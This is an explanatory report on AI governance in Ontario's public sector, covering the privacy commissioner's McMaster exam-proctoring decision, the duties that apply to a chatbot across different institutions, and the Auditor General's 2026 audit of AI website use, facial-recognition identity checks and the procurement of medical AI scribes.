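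Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, takes a similar view. In *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, she writes that the principles fill a gap left by the province's delay in regulating and show institutions what the two bodies expect. She considers it indisputable that both will have to deal with complaints about AI, and notes that the IPC has already looked into exam proctoring, AI note-takers in health care and campus vending machines with face detection. Scassa chairs the expert group that advises the province on AI, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*.

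The exam proctoring case shows how the IPC can use expectations that are not in any statute. In January 2021 a student complained about software that McMaster University used for online exams. One program, Respondus Monitor, recorded students through their webcams and used AI to analyze their faces, posture, gaze and speech for signs of cheating. It then gave instructors a report of suspicious events.

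The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (28 February 2024) began by applying FIPPA. Commissioner Kosseim found that the university could lawfully collect the information because the software needed it to proctor exams. But the notice to students was inadequate, the contract did not protect their information well enough, and the university had let the vendor use recordings to improve its product without students' consent.

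Kosseim then went further. She acknowledged that no law or binding policy specifically governed AI in Ontario's public sector, but recommended "additional guardrails" anyway. McMaster should:

- carry out an algorithmic impact assessment;
- consult students, particularly those from marginalized groups;
- let any student choose an in-person exam instead;
- give students an informal way to challenge a flag before a formal misconduct process;
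- check that the vendor had lawfully obtained the data used to train its algorithms;
- prohibit the vendor from training algorithms on students' information without their consent;
- keep monitoring the software for bias.

Most of these reappear in some form in the joint principles two years later. The reasons for the opt-out also help explain why the OHRC became involved. Kosseim cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often, but had no mandate to make findings under human rights law.

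The whole list was advisory, as were the remedies for the breaches of FIPPA. The university had to report back within six months, and it had already committed to using the federal government's algorithmic impact assessment tool. In a similar case today, the IPC could use the powers it gained in July 2025 to order a university to stop an unlawful use of recordings. It probably could not order the university to offer in-person exams, since FIPPA gives no right to opt out of AI. The joint principles make such a recommendation more predictable and harder to dismiss, but not binding.

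Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators also used the six principles in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2026), a resolution they adopted on 15 September 2026 and published on 29 October. It cites the Ontario document among other guidance. The regulators asked governments to pass or amend laws so that AI in health meets the principles, and to legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses such AI to have an accountability framework. The resolution does not bind hospitals either.

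### One chatbot in four institutions

Suppose that a ministry, a public hospital, a school board and a city each buy the same chatbot from an outside company. It answers questions from the public and collects names and contact details. All four are public sector entities that the Act could reach, and all four come under FIPPA or MFIPPA, as slides by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2026) set out. Their obligations still differ a good deal:

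| Instrument | Ministry | Hospital | School board | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's AI sections | No duties yet | No duties yet | No duties yet | No duties yet |
| AI Directive | Binding | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Duty to write a privacy impact assessment | Binding (FIPPA) | Binding (FIPPA) | From 1 January 2027 (MFIPPA) | From 1 January 2027 (MFIPPA) |
| Health privacy law | Usually does not apply | Binding for patients' health information | Usually does not apply | Only for any health services it runs |
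| Cyber security regulation (O. Reg. 51/26) | Does not apply | Binding if in a prescribed group | Binding | Does not apply |
| Pupils' data regulation (O. Reg. 52/26) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Binding if the company receives pupils' data | Does not apply |
| Human Rights Code | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Joint principles | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

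Only the ministry has to assess the chatbot's risks as an AI system, report them and tell users that the service relies on AI. The ministry may also have less choice of product. Global News reported that Ontario's civil servants cannot use ChatGPT or Google Gemini in most cases because of security concerns, while the government encourages them to use Microsoft Copilot.

The hospital has the heaviest privacy duties if patients type in their symptoms. The school board may have to include the chatbot in its notice to families. The city has the fewest obligations of the four, at least until January 2027. Its chatbot could give a resident the wrong deadline for a tax appeal, and none of the instruments in the table would have required the city to test it for accuracy. The joint principles recommend such testing but are not binding.

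Some local bodies have written their own rules. The Brant Haldimand Norfolk Catholic District School Board tells staff how to use chatbots and similar tools in administrative work in its *Guidelines for Responsible Corporate Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites both the joint principles and the AI Directive, although neither binds the board. A city council could also adopt the joint principles as municipal policy and require its staff to follow them, but a later council could just as easily drop them.

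## The Auditor General's 2026 audit of AI in the Ontario government

The AI Directive leaves all the checking to the government itself. An outside check came from Auditor General Shelley Spence, who published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* on 12 May 2026. The Auditor General is an independent officer of the Legislative Assembly who examines how well the government runs its programs.

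### What the auditors examined

The Auditor General examined whether the Ministry, acting for the whole Ontario Public Service (OPS), had effective processes for planning AI adoption, choosing suitable and secure tools, and preparing its workforce. The audit covered January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the government's AI strategy and guidance, and reviewed security assessments, purchasing files and usage data. They also checked whether a selection of AI projects from the five fiscal years up to 2024/25 complied with the Directive. The report does not give the number of projects tested or the share that complied, and it describes only one of them in detail, so it is hard to tell how typical that project is.

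The auditors could not test compliance with the Act's AI sections because those sections imposed no duties. Instead, they compared the Ministry's practice with the Directive and with what other governments and companies do. Outside the OPS, they looked only at the purchase of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations. Their findings therefore provide little evidence of how universities, school boards or cities use AI.

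Spence concluded that the Ministry's processes were not consistently effective. She made ten recommendations, five to the Ministry and five to Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency.

### Staff use of AI websites

Between April and August 2025, 12,000 civil servants visited about 400 AI-related websites. Microsoft Defender, a security tool, scores each site from zero to 10, and the auditors treated a score of five or lower as unsafe. By that standard, 244 of the sites, about 60%, were unsafe. This percentage counts each site once, regardless of how many people visited it or how often.

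The Ministry could see which sites staff visited, but it did not monitor whether they uploaded personal information and had no controls to prevent accidental uploads. The audit shows that health card numbers or vendor contracts could have leaked, but not whether any did.

Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website the government had approved. All staff had access to it from October 2024, but it made up only about 6% of their generative AI use between late April and mid-August 2025. Copilot's data protection came on automatically in Microsoft Edge, but staff could bypass it by using Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government account.

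The Ministry had offered a course on responsible AI use since January 2024. It covered what staff may and may not upload, and the auditors considered it comprehensive. But it was voluntary, and only 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed it by August 2025.

The Ministry agreed with all the recommendations on staff use. It reports that it has since blocked high-risk websites and is setting up regular assessments to find others. It is still working out how to ensure that everyone takes the course, and is considering its options on browsers. It also reports that Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 monthly users, which would be roughly 42% of staff. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier 6%, which measured use rather than the number of users. Someone who opens Copilot once a month and another chatbot every day would still count as a monthly Copilot user. The auditors have not verified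 any of these later steps.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, disputed the finding, telling reporters that "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use" (CHCH, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*). His claim conflicts with the Ministry's data for 2025, unless he meant the situation after the Ministry had blocked the other sites. He also said that IT staff would speak to employees who used unapproved sites (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, 2026).

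### The identity verification system

The auditors describe one project in detail, the Document Verification Service, which the Ministry bought from the payments company Interac. It will let people prove their identity online. A user takes a live video and smiles or moves their face when asked, and facial recognition software checks that they are a real person and who they claim to be. This was due to be the first AI system that the OPS launched for the public. The Ministry expects people to use it eventually for social assistance and health programs, so a wrongful rejection could delay someone's benefits.

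According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the Directive requires ministries to choose systems that vendors have trained and tested on representative data. The Ministry had two test reports from the vendor. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group the report called "too small". The second, from February 2023, tested whether the system could detect fake faces, but included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

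A sample of 214 people is too small because the test could easily miss a serious bias against a small demographic group. A group that made up 5% of the sample would have about 11 members. A system that wrongly rejected 24% of that group would still accept all 11 about one time in 20.

The auditors also found that the product gave little insight into how it reached its decisions. The Ministry had not challenged the gaps in the vendor's tests, and it had no plan for better testing or for monitoring bias after launch.

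The Ministry agreed to validate vendors' tests. It says it is introducing the system in phases and testing it on diverse users, and that people can use other channels, such as going in person. These other channels are probably the most useful protection for someone the software rejects. The Ministry also mentions basing AI systems on approved data sources and strictly controlling their behaviour, but these measures sound more relevant to chatbots than to facial recognition.

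### Approving and tracking projects

The identity system's problems raise the question of who is supposed to notice such gaps. An AI project in the OPS goes through these stages:

1. Senior officials in a ministry identify the need, assess the risks and help complete the AI Workbook, a form based on the Directive.
2. The AI Executive Steering Committee, which dates from December 2024, reviews the risks and the proposed measures of success, and decides whether to endorse the project.
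3. The Information Technology Executive Leadership Council, a group that sets the government's IT priorities, decides whether to approve it.
4. The government tracks the project after endorsement.

The Ministry had not set roles, guidelines or timelines for the tracking. The Directive requires ministries to monitor their systems and keep risk assessments up to date. But if a vendor replaced the model behind a chatbot a few months after endorsement, nobody at the centre of government would clearly be responsible for checking whether the old assessment still applied. The report mentions this gap only in a note to a diagram. None of the ten recommendations deals with it directly, so the Ministry did not have to respond to it.

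The auditors also reviewed the OPS's AI Strategy of November 2024, whose four priorities are better services, AI skills among staff, shared technology and governance. They acknowledged that Ontario had acted early, since only Quebec and the federal government had comparable public strategies by September 2025. Ontario's strategy set goals and assigned roles, but it had no milestones, measurable outcomes or dedicated budget. It also did not identify the sectors where AI would be most useful or consider AI's environmental effects.

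The Ministry also had not named any prohibited uses, although the Act lets cabinet ban some by regulation. The auditors compared Ontario with the European Union, as the IPC had done in 2024. The Ministry agreed to improve the strategy with clear priorities, action items and a timeline for regular reviews, but did not mention prohibitions in its reply. The Management Board of Cabinet could amend the Directive to prohibit a use in ministries and agencies without waiting for a new strategy.

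### How well the AI scribes did in tests

The Ministry of Health started a program to help clinicians adopt AI scribes. Supply Ontario then ran a competition for vendors, in consultation with the ministry, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools. Twenty vendors won a place on a list of approved suppliers. The arrangement runs from 27 April 2025 to 27 April 2028, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. Health-care providers can buy from the list but do not have to.

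Supply Ontario sent all the bidders the same two simulated recordings of consultations. The bidders ran them through their own software and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health checked whether the notes matched the conversations. The results for the 20 approved vendors were poor:

- 9 fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found", when nobody in the recording had mentioned these things;
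- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, including 6 that did so in both.

All 20 approved vendors made at least one of these kinds of error. Twelve recorded a wrong drug and 17 missed mental health details, so at least nine did both.

These procurement tests did not measure harm to patients, and two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes in a clinic. The results may also overstate the scribes' accuracy. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version.

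However, the products have changed since then. Will Falk, a health-care consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit judged scribes from 2024 and how the province had bought them, not how doctors use them now. His objection fairly limits what the tests can prove about today's scribes, but it does not explain why Supply Ontario approved vendors whose notes contained these errors.

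Falk and Crawford both argued that clinicians review the notes. Crawford also said the errors had arisen only in testing, not in use with doctors, CHCH reported. The errors did come from tests, but vendors had been on the approved list for a year by then, and Spence said her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her appointment. Crawford himself said doctors using scribes were saving an average of five to seven hours a week. The C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity* (2026) also describes strong demand from clinicians and measurable benefits.

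How much a review helps probably depends on the error. A doctor who has just prescribed one drug may well notice another drug's name in the note. A missing remark about a patient's anxiety is harder to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to it. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy.

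In its guidelines, OntarioMD tells doctors to check the notes, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. Spence recommended making this confirmation compulsory. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working with vendors to see whether future purchases could include it. England has stricter rules for the products. Since April 2025, its health service has told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that vendors have registered as medical devices.

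### How the vendors won approval

Supply Ontario's scoring system helps explain how these vendors qualified. In the first stage of the competition, vendors attested that they met certain requirements. In the second, Supply Ontario scored them out of 530:

| Criterion | Maximum score | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
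| Security, including risk assessments and outside audit reports | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had its own minimum score. A bidder that scored zero for security, accuracy and bias would lose 123 points (93 + 20 + 10) and could still reach 407. A bidder with no presence in Ontario would lose 159 points, more than for those three criteria combined, and would need full marks on everything else to pass. The report gives only average scores, with no indication that any approved vendor scored zero for security, accuracy and bias.

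Spence recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weightings, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters enough weight. That argument is weak for the first stage, where Supply Ontario relied on vendors' word that they met the requirements.

Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future, which could help more than new weightings. If vendors needed at least 15 out of 20 for accuracy, a high score for having an Ontario head office could not make up for inaccurate notes. However, Supply Ontario's reply mentions minimums only as a way to emphasize security and privacy, so they may not cover accuracy or bias.

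Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments, partly because the rules let bidders provide a timeline for sending documents later. Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' assurances that patient data would stay in Canada. It asked vendors to describe their controls on bias but didn't require test results, so a scribe that misunderstands certain accents could be approved.

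Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations about evidence. It reports that all current scribe contracts now require an outside security report every year. It will require bias test results in future AI purchases and consider live demonstrations. The Healthy Debate opinion article *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) calls independent verification the most important recommendation. It notes that Supply Ontario's next big health project is to lead the purchase of a province-wide medical record system for primary care.

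### Follow-up since May 2026

Supply Ontario had already invited more vendors on 15 January 2026 to apply for the scribe list (Supply Ontario, 2026). Spence's scoring recommendations apply to future purchases and may have come too late for that round.

The legislature's Standing Committee on Public Accounts considers the Auditor General's reports and can hold public hearings on them. Its agenda for 25 May included a closed briefing on the AI audit and the three other special reports that Spence had published the same day (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2026). At that meeting, the committee voted to review the other three, on special education, truck driver licensing and family support payments (transcript, Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2026). It did not select the AI audit, and there is no sign that it has since held a public hearing on it. It can still ask the Ministry and Supply Ontario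 for progress updates, as it does for all of the Auditor General's reports (Auditor General of Ontario, *Report on the Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2025).

Spence's annual report, which runs to more than 500 pages, followed on 1 December 2026. *Ontario's auditor general has released her latest report. Here are the highlights* (Freeman, 2026) covers subway planning, animal welfare, government advertising and vaccination, but not AI. The office plans to check in two years, in 2028, whether the government has carried out the May recommendations, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Ontario Auditor General Releases Four Special Reports* (2026).

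### What an AI regulation could have changed

Cabinet could have made a regulation under the Act requiring ministries to control their staff's use of AI websites, but the Ministry could already block websites without one, and it did so after the audit.

The identity system suggests that binding rules alone would not be enough. According to the auditors, the Ministry bought the system without the representative testing that the Directive already required. A regulation repeating that requirement could have failed in the same way, because the Act provides no inspector and no penalties. A duty to publish test results before launch might have worked better, because outsiders could then have seen that the vendor had tested only 214 people.

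A regulation would have made more difference to project tracking and prohibited uses. Cabinet could have required an accountability framework specifying who was responsible for monitoring each system and what records they had to keep. It could also have banned specific uses across the public sector, which the Ministry has no power to do alone.

Whether a regulation covers an AI scribe depends on who uses it. Cabinet could name hospitals in a regulation and require them to test scribes and supervise their use. Such rules might also cover incidents like one the Auditor General of Ontario describes from September 2024, when an unapproved transcription tool recorded a hospital meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Health privacy law already applied to that breach, which was reported to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario.

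Many family doctors, however, work in private practices, which are not public sector entities, so no regulation under the Act could make them check their notes. The Act does not cover the companies that sell the scribes either. It is also unclear whether a regulation could have fixed Supply Ontario's scoring, because the AI duties apply to bodies that use or intend to use AI systems, and an agency that draws up a list of vendors for others arguably does neither.

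The province has more influence over private practices through contracts and funding. Supply Ontario could require vendors to offer a sign-off feature to stay on its list, although doctors could still buy a scribe from an unlisted vendor. A technical standard under section 8 might reach those vendors indirectly. If hospitals could use only scribes that met the standard, vendors would have a commercial reason to sell the same version to private practices.
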